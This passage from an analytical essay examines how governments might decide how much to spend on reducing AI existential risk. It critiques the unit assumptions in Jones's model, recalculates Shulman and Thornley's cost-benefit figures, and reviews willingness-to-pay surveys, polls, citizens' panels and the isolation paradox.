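The 10 in this product looks like a mistake. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP removes half of a risk that people would pay 0.6 years' GDP to remove completely. They would be spending a year's GDP on safety worth about 0.3 years' GDP to them, and spreading the payments over ten years wouldn't make the trade any better. Even the first dollars, which do more good than later ones, buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety each.

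The 15.8% result has the same problem:

1. Paying 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 per person.
2. This lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction of 0.33 percentage points.
3. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth about $33,000 per person.

So people would pay $88,000 for something worth $33,000 to them. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model treats spending as a share of ten years' income, but it values life in single years of consumption (180) instead of ten-year blocks (18), so people in the model pay for one year of mitigation and get ten. The rough 1.8% is also a share of one year's income. It would come to 0.18% a year if spread over a decade, or about $56 billion a year for the United States.

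Because the model multiplies the risk by the value of life, correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With a ten-year period, the 15.8% spending that Jones reports for a 1% risk is actually right for a 10% risk, and his 8.3% is right for a 5% risk. For a 1% risk, the right amount is zero. If his other baseline assumptions are right, the risk has to exceed about 2.4% before any spending is worthwhile. The average of 8.1% is too high for the same reason, and the share of runs with zero spending must be larger than 33.1%.

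These detailed figures come from a March 2025 draft. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), still concludes that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. Jones also repeated the 8% average in his January 2026 interview with Gilson. The corrected model could still support a large budget, but only for someone who thinks the risk in the coming decade is well above 1%.

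### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley avoid this difficulty by comparing the total cost of a programme with its total benefit. They list measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and project that funding them all for a decade would cost the US government less than $400 billion. They expect the measures to lower the risk of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

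1. Such a catastrophe would by definition kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
2. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
4. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
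5. If the benefit comes only after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion today.

The programme passes even though these assumptions are unfavourable to it. The $7 million was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and the calculation assumes the government pays all the costs on the first day. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes without counting anyone else.

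With the current official value of $14.2 million, the benefit doubles to about $1.3 trillion. The Biden administration replaced the 7% rate with 2% in 2023. President Trump then ordered officials to bring back the 2003 guidance, which includes the 7% rate, according to the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Shulman and Thornley's own best guess is that the programme would lower the risk by 0.5 points. With a value of $11.8 million and a rate of 3%, they estimate the benefit at $8.05 trillion, which is over 20 times the cost.

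The result is less secure if the government values life at the rate it uses for medical treatment. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year, the benefit would be about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the traditional US threshold of $50,000, the benefit would be half that. The programme as a whole would then fail a cost-benefit test, although its most cost-effective parts could still pass.

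Most of this money would pay for pandemic defences, including wastewater monitoring. Very little would go to AI safety and governance, which Shulman and Thornley put at up to $10 billion for the decade. On their unfavourable assumptions, that $10 billion would justify its cost if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That seems a small reduction to require, although nobody has measured whether any AI safety programme achieves it.

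### How good are the estimates of risk and effectiveness?

Jones is much less optimistic than Shulman and Thornley about how far spending can reduce risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the 0.1 points that Shulman and Thornley expect. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because their programme also covers nuclear war and pandemics, where money can buy well-understood measures. But neither figure comes from data. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, each consistent with what we know, and whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Jones asks how much spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk.

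It isn't clear what such spending would consist of. Lashkari (2023), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in conference slides titled *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. (The slides are dated 2023 but discuss Jones's 2025 paper.) If a safety rule delays a useful system by a year, the delay is part of the rule's cost, and neither calculation includes it.

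Both works rely on expert judgment for the probability of catastrophe. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024) of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and the means were above 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate is 10% over a century, which he gets by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put the risk before 2070 above 10%. Shulman and Thornley say their own estimate is closer to Ord's. These two 2025 works thus rely largely on older opinions, and the same experts might well answer differently after the recent progress in AI.

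These estimates also cover different lengths of time, which greatly affects how much spending they justify. If Ord's 10% risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 1% per decade, and optimal spending in the corrected version of Jones's model is zero. If the whole 10% falls in the next ten years, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Ord's figure alone doesn't determine which of these cases applies.

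Lashkari doubts that surveys of this kind are reliable at all, citing overconfidence and framing effects. He also quotes critics who say that the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley concede that small changes in wording moved researchers' answers implausibly far in an earlier survey. The survey they cite also asked about extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment together. A value of life measures only the harm of dying, so applying it to the survey's 5% treats disempowerment as if it always meant death.

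A ministry that distrusts all the probabilities could plan for the worst one it finds credible, which Lashkari calls ambiguity aversion. It would then need a reason to consider a 10% probability credible but not a 50% one.

### From tiny risks to a large, shared one

Workers' and shoppers' choices reveal what they would pay to avoid small dangers that they mostly face alone. Some economists and lawyers think it is reasonable to use these choices to value a danger that is a thousand times larger and that everyone faces together. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, used values of life to argue in *Catastrophe* (2004) that people would pay a great deal to avoid existential risks. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck have applied the same values to disasters that kill many people.

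The most obvious difficulty is that few people have the $1 million that simple multiplication would ask of them to remove a risk of 1 in 10. Long before their money runs out, each further dollar becomes harder to part with, so they will pay less than multiplication implies. Jones's model allows for this. With the units corrected, the most that people would pay to remove a risk completely, as a share s of their consumption every year for ten years, satisfies

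s/(1 − s) = risk × 180 ÷ 10.

Leaving out discounting, this gives the following amounts:

| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | Allowing for growing sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 18% | 15% |
| 5% | 90% | 47% |
| 10% | 180% | 64% |

For small risks the two columns match, so multiplication is good enough. That includes Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost about $120 per American per year. But multiplication gives an impossible answer for a risk of 10%.

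The figures in the right-hand column aren't very reliable either, because they depend on how quickly sacrifices become painful. Jones sets the number that measures this at 2, but Lashkari notes that studies of how the value of life rises with income imply a number between 0.3 and 0.8. At 0.5, people would give up 99% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk, which is hard to believe. Wage data can't settle which number is right, because no wages reflect a 10% chance of human extinction.

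The table also shows why a ministry can't value each danger separately and add up the results. Removing a 5% risk from either AI or pandemics alone would be worth 47% of consumption. Removing both would be worth about 64%, rather than the sum of 94%, because people who have already paid to remove one risk have less left to pay for the other. Martin and Pindyck made this point more generally in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015).

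Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. When a roofer dies in a fall, his children and his town survive him. In an extinction they would die too, and many people would surely pay more to prevent that than to prevent only their own death. Shulman and Thornley note that the EPA and the UK Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because dying of cancer is more unpleasant. But a shared death might matter less to some people. A parent who buys life insurance worries about leaving a family behind, and extinction would leave no family behind. We can't tell from wages for dangerous work which effect is larger.

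### The comparison with Covid

Jones cites the pandemic as evidence that people will make sacrifices on this scale. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile to reduce a risk that many experts consider at least as large.

He admits that the comparison has limits. The pandemic was short, whereas people in his model pay for a decade, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model, Jones and two colleagues found that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid all Covid deaths, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%. Lashkari adds that Covid was killing identifiable people and the cost of limiting it was fairly well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative. He thinks climate change might be a better parallel. The United States spends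 about 0.6% to 1.2% on climate mitigation and prevention, even though the trends are more predictable.

The comparison is also weaker evidence than it seems that people value their lives at $10 million. If losing 4% of GDP, about $3,400 per person, prevented another 0.3% of the population from dying, each prevented death cost $3,400 ÷ 0.003, or about $1.1 million. Americans might have been willing to pay nine times as much, but their behaviour in 2020 doesn't show it. Much of the loss also came from people who stayed at home to protect themselves, which lowered their own risk immediately. One person's payment towards AI safety barely changes that person's own risk.

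### What the method leaves out

The value people put on their own lives can also be a reason against caution. In earlier work, Jones found that people might rationally accept quite a large risk of extinction in return for AI's benefits if AI also cured diseases and lowered the death rate. The same $10 million value per life applies to a cancer patient whom a delayed AI system might have saved. His 2025 model leaves out this tradeoff by assuming that society will develop AI.

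*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of existential catastrophe. Its planner also values future welfare, so extinction is a much greater loss than in Jones's main calculation, which includes only the remaining lives of people alive today. In Jones's model, counting just one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

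Jones has to choose that weight himself, because nothing in the labour market reveals it. A ministry can apply the $14.2 million to a child who will be born in 2030, as Shulman and Thornley do when they include Americans born before 2035. But the figure comes from today's adults' choices about their own safety, and we can't infer from it whether those adults care if anyone is alive in 2150. The amount they would pay for that is their altruistic willingness to pay, which wages don't reveal because no employer has to pay workers more for a risk to people who aren't born yet.

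## Can people simply be asked what they would pay?

A survey can ask people directly what they would pay to protect later generations. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) gives an invented example. A country with 5 million taxpayers is planning an institute to look for life on planets outside the solar system. The institute's costs exceed its practical benefits by €40 million, but it is still worth building if taxpayers would pay more than €8 each on average (€40 million ÷ 5 million) for the discoveries themselves. Nobody sells such discoveries, so the planners survey 600 taxpayers. A ministry could ask about AI safety in the same way, and respondents could consider both their own survival and the people who might live in 2150.

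### Asking for an amount

Economists call this method contingent valuation, because the answers are contingent on a situation the researchers describe. They can ask an open question, such as "What is the most you would pay?", or show a payment card that lists amounts to choose from. Many people have no idea what a lower risk is worth to them, so researchers often name an amount and ask for a yes or no, as in a referendum on a new tax. A yes to $20 shows only that the person would pay at least $20, so researchers have to ask different people about different amounts.

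The polling centre AP-NORC (2025) used this format for climate change. It asked 3,154 US adults whether they would support a carbon fee that added a stated amount to their household's monthly energy costs. Each person saw one of six amounts, chosen at random.

| Monthly fee | Support | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| $10 | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| $20 | 29% | 28% | 42% |
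| $40 | 24% | 27% | 48% |
| $75 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| $100 | 22% | 31% | 47% |

(The rise in support between $75 and $100 could easily be chance, with only about 500 people in each group, so the calculation below uses 20% for both.)

To get an average from these answers, count each dollar of the fee at the share of people who would still pay it:

1 × 0.38 + 9 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.29 + 20 × 0.24 + 60 × 0.20 ≈ $23 a month.

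This is a minimum, partly because it assumes that nobody would pay more than $100. If the most willing fifth would pay $135 on average, the result is $30, about the average that AP-NORC announced. With roughly 130 million US households, $30 a month comes to $47 billion a year.

However, most Americans would not vote for that. Even the $1 fee had slightly more opponents than supporters, so the typical respondent would pay less than $1. The average is high only because about a fifth of people would pay $100 or more. Under Samuelson's rule, a cost-benefit analysis should still use the $47 billion, but a government that tried to raise it through an equal fee on every household would probably lose the vote.

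### Choosing between policies

In a choice experiment, respondents compare policies that differ in several ways, including cost. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 1%. Policy A charges each household a one-off $50 tax and lowers the chance to 0.9%. Policy B lowers it to 0.7%, and the researchers vary its tax at random.

| Tax under policy B | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
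| $100 | 27% | 73% |
| $150 | 50% | 50% |
| $200 | 73% | 27% |

At $150 the respondents split evenly, so the typical household values the extra 0.2 percentage points of safety at the extra $100, or $500 per point. Across 130 million households, that is $65 billion per point.

Real experiments have too many combinations of features to read the answer off a table, so researchers fit an equation. They give each policy a score:

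score = b × (points of risk removed) − c × (tax in dollars).

The share of people who choose B then depends on how far its score is above A's:

share choosing B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of A − score of B)).

The values b = 10 and c = 0.02 fit the table. Policy A scores 10 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 50 = 0. At a tax of $100, policy B scores 10 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 100 = 1, and the formula gives 73%. The value of one point of risk is b ÷ c = 10 ÷ 0.02 = $500. Without the tax, the researchers could still estimate b but not c, so they couldn't express the value of safety in dollars.

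### Five times the safety for the same money

Both methods assume that people would pay more for more safety. *The value of safety or the value of the good?* (Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Sweden by asking 2,667 people about measures to protect pedestrians and cyclists, such as better lighting on paths. Half the respondents read that each measure would cut the risk of a serious accident by 50%, and the other half read 10%. Because small probabilities confuse people, the researchers also described the effect as a number of accidents. In a city of 10,000 people, a 50% cut would mean 10 serious accidents a year instead of 20. Respondents then chose the most they would pay per month from a card that ran from zero to over 100 kronor.

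The two groups offered almost the same amount. The group with the larger risk reduction offered about 0.3 kronor less a month, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This makes it impossible to say what preventing an accident is worth:

1. People who expected better lighting to halve the risk would pay 13 kronor a month on average, or about 155 kronor a year.
2. If all 10,000 inhabitants paid that, the city would collect 1.55 million kronor to prevent 10 accidents, or 155,000 kronor per accident.
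3. If they would pay the same for a 10% reduction, the city would collect 1.55 million kronor to prevent 2 accidents, or 775,000 kronor per accident.

A ministry would have the same trouble with AI. If each US household said it would pay $100 whether a programme lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points, the total would be $13 billion either way. The implied value of a one-point reduction would be $130 billion if the questionnaire described the smaller reduction and $26 billion if it described the larger one.

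People should pay more for five times the safety, though not necessarily five times as much. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues suggest that respondents may have valued the lighting itself rather than the lower risk. Similarly, someone who offers $100 for AI safety may simply consider that a decent contribution to a good cause. Choice experiments might reduce the problem by showing each person both a small and a large cut in risk. Some people would then offer more for the larger one just to be consistent, so researchers should still compare separate groups, each shown only one of the reductions.

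### Private purchases and public programmes

The Swedish survey also compared things people could buy for themselves with things the government could provide through a tax. These are the average monthly amounts, in kronor, for halving the risk:

| Measure | Private version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against slipping | 18.4 (studded tyres or shoes) | 11.8 (treated paths) |
| Better light | 18.8 (lights on the bicycle, helmet or clothes) | 12.9 (lighting on paths) |
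| App that warns nearby cars | 7.9 | 10.8 |

People would pay more for the private versions of the two familiar measures, as most earlier studies had found, but more for the app if it was public. The researchers tentatively suggest that people trust the authorities more than a private company to supply an app.

AI safety is usually both public and unfamiliar, and people offered less for the public app than for the other public measures. A low offer might mean that respondents don't care much about the danger or that they doubt the programme would work, and a ministry has to know which. Suppose respondents would pay $100 for a programme that was certain to work, but offer $50 because they think it has a 50% chance of working. If officials halve the $50 to allow for their own doubts about effectiveness, they count the same doubt twice and end up with $25.

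### Spending hypothetical money

People tend to overstate what they would pay in a survey because they don't actually have to pay it. The usual remedy, known as "cheap talk", is to warn respondents that people often exaggerate in such surveys and ask them to think about what they can afford. The Swedish survey included this warning, and earlier research suggests that it reduces the exaggeration. Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of their answers. In Sweden, respondents who rated their certainty at 8 or more out of 10 offered less than the rest.

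Other biases push the answers down. Between 20% and 54% of respondents offered nothing for a 50% risk reduction, depending on the measure. Some said they couldn't afford it, but others said that taxes were already high enough or that the question didn't feel real. Researchers often drop these latter answers as protests against the survey, which raises the average. This isn't always justified, since someone who thinks taxes are already high enough may really be unwilling to pay more. When Andersson Järnberg and colleagues dropped these answers, the difference between the public and the private app disappeared.

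The order of the questions also affected people's offers. Each person valued four measures in turn, and offers for the fourth were about 10 kronor lower than for the first, a drop nearly as large as the average offer for a public measure. A questionnaire that asked about AI first and pandemics last could therefore make AI look like the greater concern. Researchers can randomise the order, as they did here, or use only the first answer, but they still won't know which position gives the true value.

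Answers also vary with whether people expect the survey to affect policy. People who thought the results would influence Swedish traffic policy offered about 8 kronor more. They may have taken the questions more seriously, or they may have named a high figure to get safer roads. If a ministry announced that its survey would set the AI safety budget, it might get more careful answers, more strategic ones, or both.

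### What people say about extinction

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. In one, 185 Americans said what share of world income should go towards preventing human extinction. The median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% they thought the world was already spending.

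For the United States, 11% of GDP would be about $3.1 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost less than $40 billion a year, so these respondents were in effect endorsing a budget more than 75 times as large. It is hard to believe that they would pay it, since 11% of an $80,000 household income is $8,800 a year. The question included nothing about what the money would achieve, and a share of world income doesn't feel like one's own money.

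Answers about priorities also depended on the question. Of the same 185 people, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes. Ranking extinction higher would have meant ranking another issue, such as healthcare, lower.

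The median American in the first study put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to deserve top priority. In a further experiment, people put this threshold at 9.5% if they had first considered a danger to a city of one million, and at 20% if they hadn't. Yet the first group gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the second did. So the thresholds don't seem to determine what people want governments to do, and a ministry shouldn't derive a budget from them. These studies date from 2022 to 2024 and asked about extinction from any cause, so people might answer differently about AI today.

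Surveys can help separate concern for people now alive from concern for later generations. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to do this in a study with 2,507 participants. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Someone who cares mainly about the deaths will see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's future will see a bigger difference between the last two, because survivors of the 80% catastrophe could rebuild.

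Among people who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American one thought the step from 80% to 100% was bigger. When the researchers first pointed out that humanity could have a long future unless it died out, the shares rose to 50% and 39%. When they said the future would be free of war, crime and depression, the shares rose to 77% and 67%.

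An ordinary survey about AI catastrophe would therefore mostly measure what people would pay to protect the living. To estimate their altruistic willingness to pay for later generations, a ministry could ask one group about a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and another about extinction. Suppose people would pay $100 to make the 80% catastrophe slightly less likely. Extinction kills a quarter more people, so if they cared only about deaths, they would pay roughly $125 to reduce its chance by the same amount. If they offered $160, the extra $35 would be for humanity's future. Given the Swedish results, though, many respondents might offer $100 in both cases.

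The amount people say they would pay would also depend on how the survey describes the future. People tend to overlook the future if the survey doesn't mention it, but promising them a utopia gives them a reason to pay that may be false. A plain reminder that survivors could have descendants seems the fairest choice.

### Polls about AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a choice experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

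Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. That gap understates their preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, roughly 60% chose safety. The preference was weaker in India and not statistically significant in China.

The experiment didn't include a cost, so it can't show how much people would pay for the safer proposal. Adding a line with a yearly tax of $0, $50 or $200 would have been enough to estimate that amount. Even then, people would have been paying for "people's safety against AI harms", which could mean protection from unfair dismissal as well as from catastrophe.

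Opinion polls have the same gap. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% of 1,007 likely US voters chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation. The institute describes its research as independent, but the report's title and commentary clearly favour binding oversight. Similarly, a university survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of US adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

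Wording still made a considerable difference in the institute's poll. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

Some pollsters do mention a tradeoff. Gallup found that 80% of US adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed supported stricter regulation even if the US might lose its lead. But respondents had no way of knowing how much development would slow or what that would cost them.

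The climate poll shows how far support for a policy can differ from willingness to pay. Only 38% of Americans supported a $1 monthly fee on their own energy use, while 56% supported a carbon tax on companies. Companies would pass at least part of that tax on to customers, so some supporters were backing a charge they would have rejected on their own bill. In EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026), support for the company tax had risen to 62%, while the average amount people would personally pay had slipped to about $29 a month. Similarly, voters who want strict standards for AI developers might refuse a small tax to pay for inspectors.

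No published survey appears to have asked people what they would pay to lower the risk of AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts willingness to pay to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction at 70% or more of yearly consumption, but Growiec and Prettner calculated that figure from an economic model. ORI's *The End of the World*, a US project that began in May 2025, plans nationally representative surveys and experiments on extinction, which would be a good place to ask people what they would pay.

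A survey asking people what they would pay to reduce AI harm would have to specify the harm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most. Because the researchers want to mobilise the public, they measured which messages would move people to act, and people can value protection from a harm even if a message about it doesn't move them to act. Still, if a survey asked what people would pay for "AI safety" without explaining the term, many would probably state what they would pay to protect their jobs.

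### Letting a briefed panel decide

People answering a questionnaire have a few minutes to value something most of them have never thought about, while a citizens' panel could have several days. The organisers would select members at random, brief them, let them question experts who disagree with each other, and ask them to settle on an amount.

In 2014, Melbourne's city council asked about 40 randomly selected residents and business owners to advise on its ten-year financial plan. They recommended raising local property taxes faster than inflation, which few candidates would promise before an election. But they were dealing with familiar services such as roads and parks, and could see what the city already spent on them.

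A panel's answers about AI would depend much more on its briefing. In *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered before and after a public lecture at Harvard. But in an experiment by Coleman and colleagues, people who took a 10 to 15 minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by harms put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, compared with 12% for people who didn't, although the two groups gave extinction the same priority.

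What panel members hear first also matters. A questionnaire on AI from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) opens with the technology's uses and benefits, including new drugs and several trillion dollars of economic growth. A panel whose briefing began with the risk of engineered viruses might well choose a bigger safety budget.

The organisers could check for this by running several panels with different briefings. They should also offer some panels a risk reduction of 0.1 points and others 0.5 points. If both groups chose $10 billion, several days of discussion would have done no better than the Swedish payment card. If the panels offered the larger reduction chose a suitably larger amount, the ministry would have a value for each point of risk. It would not be quite the value in Samuelson's rule, because the members would be deciding as citizens what everyone should pay.

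## Why might votes and laws show what purchases do not?

A person who would never donate money to protect later generations may still vote for a tax that makes everyone contribute, including her. If many people are like this, the laws they support are better evidence of their altruistic willingness to pay than what they buy or donate. Stephen Marglin explained in 1963 how such a person could be consistent. Sen (1967) developed the argument, which economists call the isolation paradox, in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*.

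### Saving alone and voting together

Suppose 1,000 people can each give up $1 to provide $2 for people in the future. Each cares about others less than herself, counting a future person's dollar as 0.2 of her own and a contemporary's dollar as 0.1.

1. If she acts alone, she loses $1. Future people gain $2, which she counts as 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so she keeps her dollar.
2. If a law makes everyone pay, she loses $1 and 999 contemporaries lose $1 each. She counts the total cost as 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9.
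3. Future people then gain $2,000, which she counts as 2,000 × 0.2 = 400, so she votes for the law.

The others reason the same way, so the law passes unanimously even though none of them would have saved anything on their own. An economist who looked only at their voluntary savings would conclude that they place no value on the future.

The result is less noble than it sounds, because under the law the voter pays almost entirely with other people's money, which she counts at a tenth as much as her own, and they do the same with hers. When she acts alone, she pays with her own money, which she counts in full.

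She wouldn't pay voluntarily even if she knew that the other 999 were paying, because her own dollar would still cost her 1 and bring her only 0.4. Sen distinguished this isolation paradox from an "assurance problem", in which each person is willing to pay as long as everyone else does (Karbowski, 2016, *Discussion on the Social Rate of Discount*). A convincing promise from the others is enough to solve an assurance problem, but the isolation paradox requires compulsion, so donations to even a well-organised drive would understate how much people want the future protected.

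Without a law, even people who care only about their own descendants may save too little. Broome (1992) points out in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* that some of what they save will reach other people's descendants, for example through inheritance taxes. With AI safety, even more of the benefit goes to other people's descendants, since nobody can prevent a global catastrophe for her own grandchildren alone.

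### When the vote fails

If each person counts a contemporary's dollar as 0.5 of her own rather than 0.1, the law costs her 1 + 999 × 0.5 = 500.5. The gain is still 400, so she votes against it. She votes differently because she cares more about her contemporaries, even though her concern for the future is unchanged.

In a large group, people will refuse to save alone but vote to save together if

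weight on a contemporary < (dollars gained per dollar given up × weight on a future person) < 1.

The middle term is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the vote fails once the weight on contemporaries passes about 0.4. If each dollar provided $3 for the future, the middle term would be 0.6 and the law would pass again. People's votes therefore depend on how effective they think a policy is and how much they care about each other, as well as how much they care about the future. The isolation argument shows only that a society might want more protection than its members buy.

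The example also can't be used to work out how much a ministry should spend. When the law passes, each voter's gain exceeds her cost by 299.1, so she would rather pay $299 extra than see it fail. Together, the 1,000 voters would pay about $299,000 to provide $2,000 for the future, which is absurd. The figure is so high because the example assumes that people care as much about the two-thousandth dollar as about the first, no matter how many others are helping.

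*The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Warr and Wright, 1981) questions whether the paradox justifies extra public investment. Suppose people already save $3 each for later generations. If the government taxes them $1 each for the same purpose, they may save only $2, and later generations get nothing extra. Broome accepts the argument, subject to limits that Sen and others have pointed out.

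It has less force for AI safety, because there is little private spending for people to cut. Shulman and Thornley put all spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, so withdrawing all of it would offset less than a tenth of a $1 billion programme. They relied on an estimate from 2020, and if private spending is larger, people could withdraw more. Parents could also respond to the tax by leaving their children less money, but a larger inheritance would not make up for the children dying in a catastrophe.

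### Citizens and consumers

The voter in the isolation paradox has the same values whether she is saving or voting, but the philosopher Mark Sagoff thought that people apply different standards in the two roles. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he described asking his students about a ski resort that Disney had planned for Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would enjoy skiing there, and few wanted to hike in the valley as it was. Yet nearly all opposed the resort because they thought building it would be wrong.

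Sagoff sees the students' opposition as a judgment about what their society should do, which others can support or dispute with reasons. On this view, asking what it was worth to them in dollars would be a mistake, like settling a trial by asking jurors what they would pay for each verdict. The belief that no generation may gamble with the survival of later ones is also a judgment of this kind. Someone who holds it may well answer zero in protest if a survey asks her to price it.

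Economists reply that acting on a citizen's judgment still has an opportunity cost, since the money could have paid for something else. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, give the example of "conflict minerals", whose sale helps to finance mass atrocities. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies disclose their use of these minerals, and the commission estimated that its rule would cost industry about $5 billion. People who believe that companies shouldn't finance atrocities can still disagree about whether a slightly more effective rule would be worth $500 billion, or whether a slightly less effective one for $1 billion would be better. Similarly, a voter who believes that developers must test dangerous models still has to decide whether she wants a month of testing or three years.

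This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that a society should find the stopping point by adding up willingness to pay. A parliament could also debate the options and their costs and then vote, as Sagoff would presumably prefer.

### Counting moral commitments

Posner and Sunstein would include moral commitments in the cost-benefit analysis itself. They imagine a consumer, John, who cares about dolphins and suffers when they do. Cost-benefit analysis is meant to promote people's welfare, and John's distress lowers his. Agencies measure other welfare losses by what people would pay to avoid them, so they should measure John's the same way. If they leave his concern out, they treat it as worth nothing. John's willingness to pay doesn't measure the dolphins' own suffering, which is a separate matter.

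US officials have occasionally reasoned this way. The Justice Department noted that a rule on wheelchair access would pass a cost-benefit test if people who don't use wheelchairs valued it at pennies each. For a rule on prison rape, it used a survey in which Americans were willing to pay over $300,000 to prevent one case. A federal appeals court struck down an Interior Department rule on environmental damage because the rule ignored what people would pay for the continued existence of wild places. Posner and Sunstein argue that an agency that ignores such values may be acting arbitrarily, and therefore illegally.

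Not every moral commitment counts. If people would pay to bring back racial segregation, officials should ignore that willingness to pay because segregation is unconstitutional. So someone has to decide which moral views to count before anyone adds up what people would pay.

Concern for the distant future may not qualify under Posner and Sunstein's theory. They would exclude a person who is willing to pay for dolphins purely on principle and would feel nothing if the dolphins died. Many people may care about the year 2150 in this way. They won't be there to feel the loss, and if humanity is extinct, nobody else will be either. Shulman and Thornley partly answer this by noting that on some theories of welfare, a person is worse off whenever something she wants doesn't happen, even if she never finds out. A ministry that accepts such a theory can count everything people would pay. Otherwise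 it can count only the part that reflects the distress people would feel, which may be much less.

Shulman and Thornley apply the idea to what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people now alive but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a large shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save too few living people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for such goods, the government could justify spending

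$5 × 330 million = $1.65 billion a year,

which they think is enough to build extensive refuges.

The $5 figure is illustrative. It is also the total for all goods of this kind, so the government can't spend it twice. Suppose an AI safety measure costs $6 billion a year and is worth $5 billion to people alive today. Adding $1.65 billion for its benefits to later generations would make it worthwhile, but the refuges would then need another justification.

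Shulman and Thornley argue that some people who care about the future won't give the $5 to a charity because they will pay only if they know that others are paying too, which a tax can guarantee but a charity usually can't.

### The double-counting objection

The EPA has warned against adding what people would pay for benefits to others. To see why, suppose a safety measure would give Ana and Ben benefits worth $60 each and cost them $70 each.

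| What the analysis counts | Total benefit | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own benefit and cost | $120 | $140 | Reject |
| Also half of the other's benefit | $180 | $140 | Accept |
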